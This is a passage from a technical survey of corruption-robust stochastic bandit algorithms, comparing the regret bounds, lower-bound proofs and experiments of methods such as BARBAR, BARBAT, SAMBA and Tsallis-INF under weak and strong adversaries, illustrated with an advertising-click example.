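C + the sum, over all inferior arms, of log T × log(KT)/Δ + K log(1/Δₘ) log(K/Δₘ)/Δₘ

where Δₘ is the smallest gap. The last term covers the early epochs, which are too short to tell the leader from a slightly better arm. It doesn't grow with T.

In the proof, the constant multiplying C is 2,880. With 190 units of corruption, this term alone is about 547,000, more than the 100,000 that a site could lose by showing B to every visitor. The theorem establishes how regret grows with C and K, but it gives no useful guarantee for the advertising example.

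Two algorithms of this type avoided the factor K before BARBAT. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) credits them to two 2021 papers that build on BARBAR. The algorithm by Junyan Liu, Shuai Li and Dapeng Li has a bound of C + K log² T/Δₘ. CBARBAR, by Haike Xu and Jian Li, has a bound of C plus the sum of log² T/Δ. Randomised methods such as Tsallis-INF, the subject of the next section, also avoid the factor K.

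K/Δₘ can be much larger than the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. If one of nine inferior arms has a gap of 0.01 and the other eight have gaps of 0.5, the sum is 116, while K/Δₘ is 1,000.

### SAMBA

BARBAR and BARBAT both have regret on the order of log² T on clean data, because they test every arm on the order of log T times in each of up to log T epochs. Liu, Wang and Fang avoid the extra logarithm with SAMBA, an algorithm that Walton and Denisov designed for ordinary bandits. It stores only a probability for each arm, which starts at 1/K, and draws an arm from these probabilities in every round, without dividing the rounds into epochs.

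The arm with the highest probability is the leader. After a pull, the learner updates the probabilities with a step size α:

- If it pulled another arm, with probability p, and received a reward R, that arm's probability rises by αpR. The leader's falls by the same amount.
- If it pulled the leader, every other arm's probability p falls by αp²R/q, where q is the leader's probability. The leader gains what the others lose.

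Say that A leads with probability 0.99, B has 0.01, and α is 0.1. A click on B raises B's probability by 0.001, and a click on A lowers it by about 0.00001. Clicks on A are about 120 times as frequent, so B loses slightly more than it gains. On average, the change in an arm's probability per round is

αp² × (the arm's mean reward − the leader's mean reward)

An arm that is better than the leader therefore tends to rise, and a worse one tends to fall.

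A false reward changes the probabilities once, and the learner never uses it again. If A leads and the adversary changes the rewards by c in one round, it can raise B's probability by at most 2αcp² on average. Each honest round then lowers it by about αΔp². Liu, Wang and Fang prove that the probabilities recover in at most about 4c/Δ rounds on average, or 40 rounds for one false click and a gap of 0.1. Their bound on the regret is on the order of

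K log T/Δₘ + C/Δₘ

They call this asymptotically optimal, and its growth with T and C is optimal when the gap is fixed. But the corruption term is larger than BARBAT's by a factor of 1/Δₘ, which is 10 in the advertising example.

Choosing α for SAMBA also requires some knowledge of the gap, because the proof requires α to be smaller than Δₘ/(r − Δₘ), where r is the best arm's mean reward. For the two advertisements, this limit is 0.2. Walton and Denisov's bound for clean data is K log T/(αΔₘ) plus a constant, and it becomes K log T/Δₘ only if α is treated as a constant. When the gap is small, α must be small too, so the first term grows like K log T/Δₘ².

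The table leaves out constant factors and writes all logarithms of K, T and 1/δ as log T. Sums are over the inferior arms. The last column shows the coefficient of C when there are ten arms and every gap is 0.1.

| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Order of the regret | Multiple of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | C, T | sum of (log T/Δ + C) | 9 |
| Fast and slow copies | C, T | sum of log T/Δ if clean, KC × sum of log² T/Δ if corrupted | 900 log² T |
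| Multi-layer race | T | (KC + 1) × sum of log² T/Δ | 900 log² T |
| BARBAR | T | KC + sum of log² T/Δ | 10 |
| BARBAT | nothing | C + sum of log² T/Δ + a term that doesn't grow with T | 1 |
| SAMBA | a lower bound on the smallest gap | C/Δₘ + K log T/Δₘ | 10 |

### Experiments

Liu, Wang and Fang compared SAMBA with four other algorithms over 100,000 rounds. The main tests used an α of 0.05, corruption budgets of up to 5,000 and nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9. The corruption came in one block at the start, in every second round from the start, in one block from round 25,000, or in random rounds among the first 10,000. They ran most tests 100 times.

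SAMBA had the lowest regret in most of the tests. Its advantage was clearest without corruption and shrank as C grew. The next table gives the average regret for different numbers of arms, with 3,000 units of corruption in one block starting at round 25,000. The running times are from the tests with nine arms. The method labelled "Mirror descent" solves an optimisation problem in every round.

| Algorithm | 6 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 30 arms | Time per run |
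|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 884 | 1,055 | 3,534 | 2.3 s |
| Fast and slow copies | 1,474 | 2,265 | 3,520 | 12,661 | 1.3 s |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 8,814 | 3,599 | 10,696 | 0.7 s |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,901 | 6,285 | 14,644 | 0.8 s |
| Mirror descent | 2,038 | 2,840 | 3,323 | 10,189 | 1,733 s |

CBARBAR has a better proven bound than BARBAR but did worse in every column except the one for eight arms. BARBAR's regret with eight arms was more than twice its regret with ten, probably because the block of corruption happened to hit a critical part of an epoch.

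These attacks were also mild. With six arms, SAMBA's regret was only about a fifth of C, although a well-planned attack can cause clean regret on the order of C. All four schemes choose when to corrupt by round number, so none tests an adversary that waits until the algorithm is vulnerable.

The tested versions of BARBAR and CBARBAR also differed from the theory. They pulled each arm a fixed number of times per epoch, in blocks, while the proof for BARBAR relies on random draws to spread the corruption across the arms. SAMBA may also have benefited from a value of α that its theorem doesn't cover. If 30 arms have evenly spaced means between 0 and 1, the theorem requires an α below about 0.036, but the main tests used 0.05.

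Hu and Chen tested BARBAT with ten learners that faced the same arms and shared their results. In slides for the conference version, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, they report averages over 50 runs of 50,000 rounds, with 12 or 16 arms and a C of 2,000 or 5,000. BARBAT had lower regret per learner than the three other methods, and its regret rose least when C increased. In two of those methods, the learners didn't share data, so each had about a tenth as much to learn from. The third, DRAA, is a cooperative algorithm, which makes it the fairer comparison.

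### Why fast learning on clean data has a price

Clean regret on the order of C is unavoidable, but Exp3 keeps corrupted regret on the order of √T however large C is. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with regret on the order of log T/Δ on all clean problems cannot also have this kind of guarantee.

Their theorem covers bandits with two arms. For any two powers of T with exponents between 0 and 1, such as T^0.6 and T^0.9, there is some C between them for which an adversary with budget C can cause corrupted regret on the order of C, with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. In this example C is at least T^0.6, so for long runs the regret is worse than Exp3's guarantee, which is on the order of √T.

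The proof uses the learner's own efficiency against it:

1. Start with a clean problem in which arm 1 has a mean of 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has a mean of 1/2. Here Δ is a constant of at most 1/6. To keep its regret logarithmic, the learner can pull arm 1 only on the order of log T/Δ² times.
2. Divide the time between the two powers of T into periods that each run from some round C to round 3C. There are on the order of log T such periods. In at least one of them, the learner therefore pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average.
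3. Now change the problem so that arm 1 is really the better arm, with a mean of 1/2 + Δ. For the first C rounds, the adversary lowers its rewards so that its mean looks like 1/2 − Δ. This costs at most C. Then the adversary stops.
4. Until round C, the learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the clean problem. From then until round 3C, only pulls of arm 1 could reveal the difference, and the learner makes very few. With at least a constant probability, these few pulls happen to give the same rewards as in the clean problem, so the learner stays with arm 2.
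5. Between rounds C and 3C, the learner loses about Δ per round compared with arm 1, or 2ΔC in total. In the first C rounds, when arm 1 appeared to pay less, it can have gained at most about ΔC. It can't make up the rest after round 3C, because arm 1 is better from then on. The regret is therefore on the order of ΔC.

Lykouris and colleagues extend the argument to learners whose clean regret grows like (log T)^b/Δ for an exponent b below 2, where the loss is still almost on the order of C. The multi-layer race, BARBAR and BARBAT fall just outside this range because their log² T terms correspond to b = 2. Gupta and colleagues point out that a learner with slightly higher regret on clean data might therefore still have low corrupted regret when C is large.

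Lykouris and colleagues sketch a partial solution that replaces the slowest layers of the race with an algorithm for adversarial rewards. The designer picks an exponent a below 1/2. The pseudo-regret is then on the order of C, up to logarithmic factors, when C is at most on the order of T^a, and on the order of T^(a+1/2) when C is larger.

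## Randomised algorithms built for hostile rewards

BARBAR and related algorithms start from a method for fixed reward distributions and add protection against false data. Other researchers started from algorithms like Exp3, which assume nothing about the rewards, and looked for versions that also learn quickly when most rewards are uncorrupted. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret on the order of √(KT) for any rewards and on the order of (log T)/Δ per inferior arm when the rewards follow fixed distributions, without needing advance knowledge of which case applies.

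Bubeck and Slivkins set this goal in 2012. Their algorithm starts by assuming the rewards are honest, keeps testing that assumption, and switches permanently to a defensive mode if a test fails. Later versions of Exp3 needed no switch, but their regret on honest data was on the order of log² T or more. Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) achieved the best possible order of regret on both honest and hostile rewards with one short update rule. The rule also turned out to handle corrupted rewards.

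### From estimated losses to probabilities

Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF draws its arm at random and divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm. This gives an importance-weighted estimate of the arm's loss, and the other arms get an estimate of 0. The algorithm sums each arm's estimates over the rounds. Because the estimates are correct on average, a weak adversary whose corruptions add up to C can shift an arm's sum by at most C on average.

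The simplest way to use these totals would be to pull the arm with the lowest one, the leader. But a learner that always did this would stop exploring. Follow-the-regularised-leader instead chooses the probabilities that minimise

(sum over arms of probability × estimated total loss) + regulariser

where the regulariser is a function that is lower when the probabilities are more evenly spread. With an entropy function as the regulariser, the result is Exp3. Tsallis-INF uses −2√t times the sum of the square roots of the probabilities. Setting the derivative to zero gives

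probability of an arm = t/(L − x)²

where L is the arm's estimated total loss and x is the number below all the totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer finds x in a few steps of Newton's method.

Suppose the website with click rates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B has reached round 100, with estimated total losses of 40 for A and 50 for B. Always showing A would give the formula above a value of 40 − 20 = 20, and a fair coin would give 45 − 28.3 = 16.7. The minimum is about 15.2, at x = 28.7, where A has a probability of 0.78 and B has 0.22. One of three things then happens:

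- The site shows B and gets no click. It adds 1/0.22, or about 4.5, to B's total, and B's probability falls to 0.16.
- The site shows A and gets no click. It adds 1/0.78, or about 1.3, to A's total, and B's probability rises to 0.25.
- The visitor clicks. The loss is 0, so both totals stay the same and the probabilities barely move.

Lee and Orabona (2025) point out in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* that Zimmert and Seldin wrongly called their method, Tsallis-INF, online mirror descent. Tsallis-INF weights all past losses equally, so it avoids the extra weight on early data that makes mirror descent more vulnerable to corruption.

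### Why square roots suit honest data

On honest data, the difference between the totals of A and B grows by about Δ per round. Once the difference is large, B's probability is about t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Adding this up over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δ² pulls of B, the number a learner needs to tell the arms apart. Zimmert and Seldin also tried other powers of the probabilities in place of the square root, but to get the same exploration rate, the regulariser would then have to depend on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know.

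This calculation treats the estimated totals as equal to their averages, but they can be far off. By round 100,000, B's probability is about 1 in 1,000, so one missing click adds 1,000 to its total. Without corruption, the two totals would differ by only about 10,000 on average, and the random error is of the same order, so ordinary concentration inequalities can't show that A stays ahead. Zimmert and Seldin avoided the problem with an argument that doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate.

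### The self-bounding argument

Let R be the pseudo-regret on the recorded, possibly corrupted losses, and let p be the average probability of playing an inferior arm in round t. All sums below run over the rounds and the inferior arms.

1. For any losses, R is at most B × (sum of √(p/t)) + D. The terms in the sum cover the noise in the estimates and the pull of the regulariser towards an even spread. For Tsallis-INF, B can be 5/4 and D grows like K log T.
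2. In any round, the square roots of the K − 1 inferior arms' probabilities add up to at most √(K − 1). This gives the worst-case guarantee, R ≤ 2B√((K − 1)T) + D.
3. On honest data, R is exactly the sum of Δp. Corruption lowers the regret by at most 2C, so R is always at least the sum of Δp, minus 2C.
4. Write R as 2R − R. Use the upper limit from step 1 for 2R and the lower limit from step 3 for the R that is subtracted. Then R is at most the sum of (2B√(p/t) − Δp), plus 2C + 2D.
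5. Whatever the algorithm does, the expression in brackets can't exceed B²/(Δt), the value it takes at p = B²/(Δ²t).
6. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + log T. So R is at most B²(1 + log T) × (sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms) + 2C + 2D.

The argument works because a linear function eventually exceeds a square root. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and t is 10,000. If B's probability were 0.5, step 3 would assign 0.05 to that round, but step 1 allows less than 0.01. B's probability can't stay that high for long unless the corruption accounts for the difference.

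A small change turns the 2C into a square root. Write R as (1 + λ)R − λR, with λ between 0 and 1, and call the first term in step 6 S. The same steps then give R ≤ S/λ + 2λC + 2D. When 2C is larger than S, choosing λ = √(S/2C) makes this 2√(2CS) + 2D. The learner never uses λ, which appears only in the proof, so it doesn't need to know C. Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee for corrupted rewards is therefore on the order of

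sum of log T/Δ + √(C × sum of log T/Δ)

Their constants are small enough to be useful for the website. The table applies their theorem to two advertisements, a gap of 0.1 and a million page views. For clean regret, it adds 2C, the largest possible difference.

| Corruption C (weak adversary) | Limit on corrupted regret | Limit on clean regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 190 | 1,130 | 1,510 |
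| 2,000 | 3,370 | 7,370 |
| 20,000 | 5,660 | 45,660 |

For comparison, successive elimination lost almost 100,000 clicks to 190 false rewards.

Zimmert and Seldin also analyse a version that subtracts 1/2 from most losses before dividing by the probability and adds it back afterwards. This makes the estimates less noisy and cuts the constant in front of log T/Δ from 4 to 1, which is within a factor of 2 of the best possible for small gaps. But the proof adds a term of 28K log T, which raises the limit for the website on clean data from 750 to about 990.

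Lee and Orabona's proof covers only uncorrupted rewards, but it is much shorter than the original and doesn't use convex duality. Its constants are far larger, so the limit for the website would be about 38,000.

### A smaller logarithm

The logarithm in step 6 counts every round from the first, including early ones in which the worst-case limit from step 2 is lower. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, handle both limits in a single optimisation. With G for the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, they prove regret on the order of

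G × log((K − 1)T/G²) + √(C × G × log((K − 1)T/(CG)))

where each logarithm counts as at least 1. For the website, G is 10, so the first logarithm falls from 13.8 to 9.2.

The second logarithm shrinks as the corruption grows. When C reaches (K − 1)T/G, or 100,000 for the website, the corruption term is on the order of √(KT), the same as the guarantee for arbitrary rewards. The bound therefore changes smoothly as the data goes from nearly honest to fully hostile. At best, it improves on the earlier bound by a factor of √(log T/log log T), about 2.3 for a million rounds. Masoudian and Seldin prove a similar result for any algorithm that satisfies step 1, so the argument is easy to reuse in other problems.

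### Why the square root can't be improved

Ito proves that a square-root dependence on C is unavoidable when regret counts corrupted losses. With full information and N experts, an adversary can force any algorithm to incur regret on the order of log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ), unless the run is too short for regret to grow that large. This matches his upper bound for multiplicative weights up to a constant. For bandits, his lower bound is on the order of K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), so Tsallis-INF is optimal up to a factor that grows with log T. Ito conjectures that the lower bound can be raised, at least for algorithms that do well on every uncorrupted problem.

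The adversary in his proof doesn't reverse the order of the arms. It makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose there are four advertisements, one better than the rest by 0.1, and the adversary has a budget of 1,000:

1. For the first 10,000 rounds, the adversary lowers the best advertisement's click rate so that its lead shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02. This costs 0.08 per round, or 800 in total.
2. Detecting a lead of 0.02 among four arms takes on the order of 4/0.02², or 10,000 rounds. The learner can't reliably find the best arm in that time.
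3. Each wrong choice costs 0.02 on the corrupted rewards, so the regret is on the order of 200. This equals √(CK/Δ).

Ito's result is compatible with the rule that clean regret must grow at least in proportion to C, because that rule applies to regret on the true losses. Zimmert and Seldin, Masoudian and Seldin, and Ito all measure regret on the corrupted losses. In the same example, each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the regret on the true rewards, rather than 0.02, so the clean regret is on the order of 1,000, the size of the budget.

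Ito notes that the square-root bound is still the stronger result. Converting it to clean regret gives the log N/Δ + C bound that Amir and colleagues proved for experts, but their bound doesn't imply his.

### Ties and shifting click rates

The proof for Tsallis-INF assumes a single best arm. Step 1 leaves only one arm out of its sum, so if two arms tied for best, the other would stay in the sum with a gap of 0, and Step 4 would have nothing to subtract for it. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that only the proof needed this assumption. In simulations with one inferior arm, the regret didn't get worse as the number of equally good arms grew. Ito confirmed this suspicion in another 2021 paper by proving similar bounds with several best arms.

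Their other experiments compared Tsallis-INF with standard algorithms over ten million rounds, repeated 100 times. On uncorrupted rewards with fixed means, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. The less noisy version of Tsallis-INF had slightly higher regret, but much lower than UCB and Exp3.

In the next experiment, all the losses rose and fell together. In some phases the best arm had a mean loss of 0 and the others Δ, and in other phases the means were 1 − Δ and 1. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. The best arm and the gaps never changed, but UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret. An arm's average observed loss is misleading here, because an arm pulled mostly in low-loss phases looks better than it is. Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected, and its theorem covers such shifts even when the losses are also corrupted. None of these experiments included an adversary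 that falsifies rewards to mislead the learner, so they don't test the corruption bound directly.

The theorem is also weaker when false data keep arriving at a steady rate, because C then grows in proportion to T. The guarantee is then no better than √T, even if the false data are too few to hide the best arm. Zimmert and Seldin tried to prove logarithmic regret for one such case, in which the adversary can at most halve each gap, but they later found their proof was wrong and left the question open.

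### What an average can hide

Lykouris and colleagues proved that a learner with logarithmic regret on honest data must sometimes have corrupted regret on the order of C, even when C is much larger than √T. Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on honest data, and its corrupted pseudo-regret is at most on the order of √(KT). The two results are compatible because pseudo-regret is an average.

In one construction, the adversary makes arm 1 look worse than arm 2 until round C and then stops. A learner that switches to arm 1 at that point finishes with a corrupted regret of about −ΔC, and one that stays with arm 2 until round 3C finishes with about +ΔC. The average regret over many runs can be close to zero even if a fixed share of them finish with about +ΔC.

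Auer and Chiang showed in 2016 that this trade-off is unavoidable. No algorithm with the best pseudo-regret on honest data can also have the best high-probability guarantee against an adversary, or the best expected regret against an adversary that reacts to its pulls. With a reactive adversary, the best arm may differ from run to run, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) explains that a bound on regret against one fixed arm doesn't bound regret against the best arm of each run. BARBAR's guarantee has a worse corruption term, but it holds with high probability.

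The self-bounding argument also bounds only the total regret over all rounds. *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?* (2026) points out that the argument doesn't give the probability that the arm with the lowest estimated loss is the best. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, come closer to an answer for uncorrupted data. They prove that the probability of pulling a given inferior arm in round t falls at a rate of 1/t, even with several best arms, and that it can't fall faster when the best arm is unique. Their proof requires a step size less than half of Zimmert and Seldin's.

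Their limit also contains the factor K⁴/Δ⁸, which is 1.6 billion for the website, so the theorem gives no information about the first billion page views unless the unspecified constant is tiny. The rough calculation with square roots suggests a factor of 1/Δ², or 100.

A company may also want to estimate how good each advertisement is, with a margin of error. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that algorithms with regret of at most a constant times √T can't meet the stability condition that makes ordinary confidence intervals valid. If two arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls may not settle at fixed values. Halder and colleagues modify Exp3 by adding an extra penalty on small probabilities and a minimum probability for each arm. The intervals then remain valid as long as the corruption stays somewhat below √T, and the regret rises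 by a factor that is a power of log T.

### How a strong adversary defeats it

Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 also works on Tsallis-INF, and the fast learning that helps on honest data makes the attack cheaper.

Suppose a strong adversary erases every click on A. Tsallis-INF then sees the same rewards as in an uncorrupted problem where A has a click rate of 0 and B has 0.5. By Zimmert and Seldin's theorem, its regret on that problem is at most about 200, so it shows A at most about 400 times on average. The adversary therefore makes the site lose almost 100,000 clicks by erasing about 240.

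The theorem still holds because its C includes changes to arms the learner didn't pull, and by that measure this attack has a budget of about 600,000.

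## Defending against an adversary that sees each choice

Liu and Shroff's attack showed that no learner with logarithmic regret on clean data is safe from a strong adversary, which sees each pull before changing the reward. Researchers later turned this result into a general limit, then studied how well a learner can do within it.

### The limit on fast learners

Suppose that a learner guarantees a regret of at most R on clean data, where R is no more than T/16. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can then force regret that grows in proportion to T. The website with click rates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B shows why:

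1. Imagine first an honest problem in which A's click rate is only 0.4. Each view of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so the learner shows A at most 10R times on average.
2. In reality A's click rate is 0.6, but the adversary erases one in three of its clicks. The learner receives the same kind of data as in the honest problem, so it again shows A at most 10R times.
3. The adversary removes 0.2 clicks per view of A, or at most 2R in total on average.
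4. In all other rounds the site shows B and loses 0.1 clicks, for a regret of at least 0.1T − R.

The budget does not depend on the size of the gap, because a smaller gap allows the learner more pulls of A but also means the adversary needs to change each reward by less.

An adversary therefore needs less corruption to make a learner fail when that learner does better on clean data. The table sets all constant factors in the regret to 1 and uses a million rounds.

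| Growth of clean regret | Clean regret | Budget that breaks the learner | Budget per round | Forced regret at a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | 28 | 0.00003 | about 100,000 |
| √T | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 99,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 90,000 |

The real constants are larger, especially in the first row. UCB has a clean regret of about 280 on the website, which gives a budget of 560. The attack by Jun and colleagues erased the same number of clicks.

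More arms make the adversary's task easier, because it can make the learner's favourite arm look better than the arm the learner tries least. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that a budget on the order of R/d is enough when rewards depend on d features. K unrelated arms are the special case where d equals K.

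The limit also implies that a learner that can withstand a budget of C must have a clean regret of at least about C/2 on some problem. With successive elimination with wider margins, setting the budget to 200 raised the site's regret on clean data from 790 to about 1,480.

### Exploring for ever

A learner can also defend itself by giving up sublinear regret. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proposes the ε-greedy rule with a small fixed ε. If the adversary's total budget is sublinear, then over a long enough run this learner very probably earns at least 1 − ε times what the best arm would have earned, minus a sublinear amount.

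Suppose the website sets ε to 0.1 and an adversary erases A's first 1,000 clicks. The erasures take about 33,000 page views because only 5% of visitors see A. After another 167,000 or so, uncorrupted clicks lift A's average above B's. Over the million page views, the site loses about 23,000 clicks, or 4% of the 600,000 it could have had. Successive elimination lost almost 100,000 clicks after 190 were erased.

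Zuo shows that no algorithm can do fundamentally better by this standard. For every learner, some attack with a sublinear budget makes it lose a fixed fraction of the best arm's reward. In simulations with click rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and an attack budget of 1,000 over 100,000 rounds, learners that explored more found the best arm sooner but earned less afterwards.

### A known budget costs K times as much

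The limit leaves room for a learner that is told C in advance, since it can choose its exploration to match. Wang and colleagues work out how well such a learner can do in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. They begin with a lower bound on the order of KC, which holds for every algorithm, even one that knows the budget:

1. One of K arms always pays a small amount x, and the others always pay 0.
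2. Whenever the learner pulls the paying arm, the adversary reports 0. Its budget lasts for C/x such pulls.
3. After (K/2) × C/x rounds, at least half of the arms have had no more than C/x pulls each. If the paying arm is among them, the learner has seen nothing but zeros.
4. The learner has then wasted at least (K/2 − 1) × C/x rounds, each of which cost it x. The loss is (K/2 − 1)C, whatever x is.

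For ten arms and a budget of 190, the loss is 760. A weak adversary using the same strategy would have to lower the best arm's reward in every round, even when the learner pulls another arm. Its budget would run out after C/x rounds, and the learner could lose at most 190 by then.

Successive elimination with wider margins matches the lower bound. The algorithm pulls its surviving arms in turn, so its protection never depended on hiding the next pull. Wang and colleagues prove a regret on the order of

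sum of log T/Δ + KC

where the sum is over the inferior arms. The same bound holds if the learner is given too large a budget, with that figure in place of C.

Wang and colleagues also need a version whose guarantee doesn't depend on the gaps. It stops eliminating arms once each surviving arm has had about T/K pulls, then pulls the survivors equally often. Arms with gaps below x add at most xT to the regret in total, and the others add on the order of K(log T + C)/x. Choosing x to balance the two terms gives regret on the order of √(KT(log T + C)). This bound is usually worse than the √(KT log T) + KC bound for a slightly later stopping point, but it grows only with the square root of C, which makes this version useful as a building block.

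### Lowering the assumed budget in phases

Few website operators know how many false clicks to expect. The simplest approach is to assume a budget of √(T/K), which is 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The KC term is then √(KT), about the same as the regret that is unavoidable on the hardest clean problems. The guarantee no longer holds if the true budget is much larger than the assumed one, and the learner incurs the extra regret of full protection even when nobody attacks.

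The phased algorithm of Wang and colleagues avoids paying for so much protection throughout. It works like this:

1. The first phase lasts K rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before.
2. The assumed budget starts at √(T/K). After some phases it begins to halve each time, until it is about 1 in the last phase.
3. In every phase, the learner pulls the surviving arms equally often and computes new averages from that phase alone. It then drops arms by the usual rule, with margins widened for the assumed budget.

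The assumed budget eventually falls below the true one, and from then on the adversary may get the best arm eliminated. By then, however, the phases are long, so a limited amount of corruption can hide only a small difference between arms. Suppose there are two advertisements, a million page views and a true budget of 100. The first unsafe phase has roughly T/C, or 10,000, rounds. Each advertisement gets 5,000 views, so 100 false clicks move its average by 0.02. The adversary might therefore replace the best advertisement with one that is 0.02 worse, which would mean 20,000 fewer clicks over the whole run.

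In general, the difference is on the order of KC/(T/C), and over T rounds it costs KC². Later phases add less, because the difference that the adversary can hide halves each time the phase length doubles. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is on the order of

√(KT) + KC²

### Why the square can't be improved

The general limit implies that a learner with √T regret on clean data cannot have a corruption term smaller than C², even though a learner that knows C can achieve KC. An adversary with a budget on the order of √T can force linear regret on such a learner. If the learner's regret were at most √T + C^b with b below 2, then at that budget it would be on the order of √T or T^(b/2), whichever is larger. Both grow more slowly than T, which contradicts the linear regret.

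By the same reasoning, a learner with clean regret on the order of T^a can't have a bound of T^a + C^b unless b is at least 1/a. For example, accepting clean regret of T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2) would lower the smallest possible exponent of C from 2 to 1.5. If clean regret is logarithmic, no fixed power of C is enough for the added term, because a budget on the order of log T can make the regret linear in T.

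Bogunovic and colleagues observe that if the corruption budget C is below about T^(1/4), the C² term is no larger than √T, so knowing the budget makes little difference to the order of the regret.

### Choosing among copies with different budgets

Another of Wang and colleagues' algorithms runs about log₂ T copies of the early-stopping version of successive elimination, each assuming a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on). A separate algorithm learns which copy earns the most and decides which one to use in each round. Ideally it settles on the copy with the smallest assumed budget that still covers the true one.

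The guarantee depends on the selecting algorithm. With CORRAL, which was designed for choosing among bandit algorithms, expected regret is on the order of KC√T. With Exp3.P, a relative of Exp3, it is on the order of √(KC) × T^(2/3). The table compares all three bounds for two arms and a million rounds, without constants or logarithms. A dash means the bound exceeds a million and is therefore uninformative.

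| True budget | Phases: √(KT) + KC² | CORRAL: KC√T | Exp3.P: √(KC) × T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 21,000 | 200,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 447,000 |

The KC√T bound is never much better than the phased one. Its interest is theoretical, because no bound that multiplies a power of C by √T can have a smaller power. The Exp3.P version is the useful one for large budgets, and its regret stays sublinear until C is on the order of T^(2/3).

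The selection step deserves some caution because the short proof by Wang and colleagues doesn't separately address an adversary that reacts to which copy is drawn. The selecting algorithm draws this copy at random and learns from the same falsified rewards. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that COBE, a different method for choosing among copies, needs the corruption to be fixed before it samples a copy.

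### The same budget with and without sight of the arm

With ten arms and a budget of 100, a weak adversary adds on the order of 100 to the regret, even if the learner, using BARBAT, doesn't know the budget. A strong adversary adds on the order of 1,000 when the learner knows the budget and, with the phased algorithm, up to 100,000 when it doesn't. To force linear regret, a weak adversary needs a budget on the order of T against BARBAR or BARBAT, while a strong one needs only about √T against the phased algorithm. The same budget means something different for each adversary, because the strong adversary's budget doesn't count changes it would have made to arms the learner didn't choose.

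Defences against weak adversaries fail against strong ones because they rely on the adversary wasting most of its budget. Suppose BARBAR pulls an arm 100 times, at random times in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary has a budget of 50. A weak adversary has to falsify the arm's reward without knowing when BARBAR will pull it, so only about 0.5 units of corruption enter the observed rewards, which shifts their average by 0.005. A strong adversary can wait for the pulls and use its whole budget on them, which shifts the average by 0.5.

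Subsampling has the same problem. The slow copy of Lykouris and colleagues is safe only while the adversary can't tell when the learner is using it. Once a strong adversary has made the fast copy drop A, every further sample of A must come from the slow copy, so the adversary can use all its remaining corruption on those samples.

### Simulated attacks

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten arms with click rates from 0.9 down to 0.45, in steps of 0.05. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, and they repeated every test ten times. The adversary had a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 and used the UCB attack of Jun and colleagues to promote a randomly chosen inferior arm until the budget ran out.

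When the learners were given the budget, successive elimination with wider margins kept its regret sublinear at every level, as did the two versions that stop early. The fast and slow copies did poorly under attack. On clean data, the two stopping versions had the highest regret because they keep pulling inferior arms they haven't yet eliminated.

When the algorithms weren't given the corruption budget, the phased algorithm did better on clean data than elimination with a fixed assumed budget of √(T/K). The multi-layer race worked acceptably without an attack, did poorly at a corruption level of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. At 9,000, only the algorithms that choose among copies still had sublinear regret.

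These results are better evidence about one attack than about the guarantees. For ten arms and 200,000 rounds, √(T/K) is only 141, so all three attack budgets are far beyond the range in which the phased algorithm's theorem gives useful protection. Even with a known budget of 9,000, KC is 90,000, which is what a learner would lose by pulling the worst arm in every round. An attack adapted to the new algorithms might well do more damage than one designed for UCB.

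### Checking some rewards against a trusted source

All of these limits assume that the learner sees only the reported rewards. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learner pay to see the true reward of the arm it has just pulled, for instance through a secure connection or an audit.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, it stops exploring and pulls that arm for the rest of the run. It ignores all further rewards, so falsifying unverified rewards has no effect. Expected regret is on the order of the usual sum of log T/Δ, and the number of verifications is on the order of the sum of log T/Δ².

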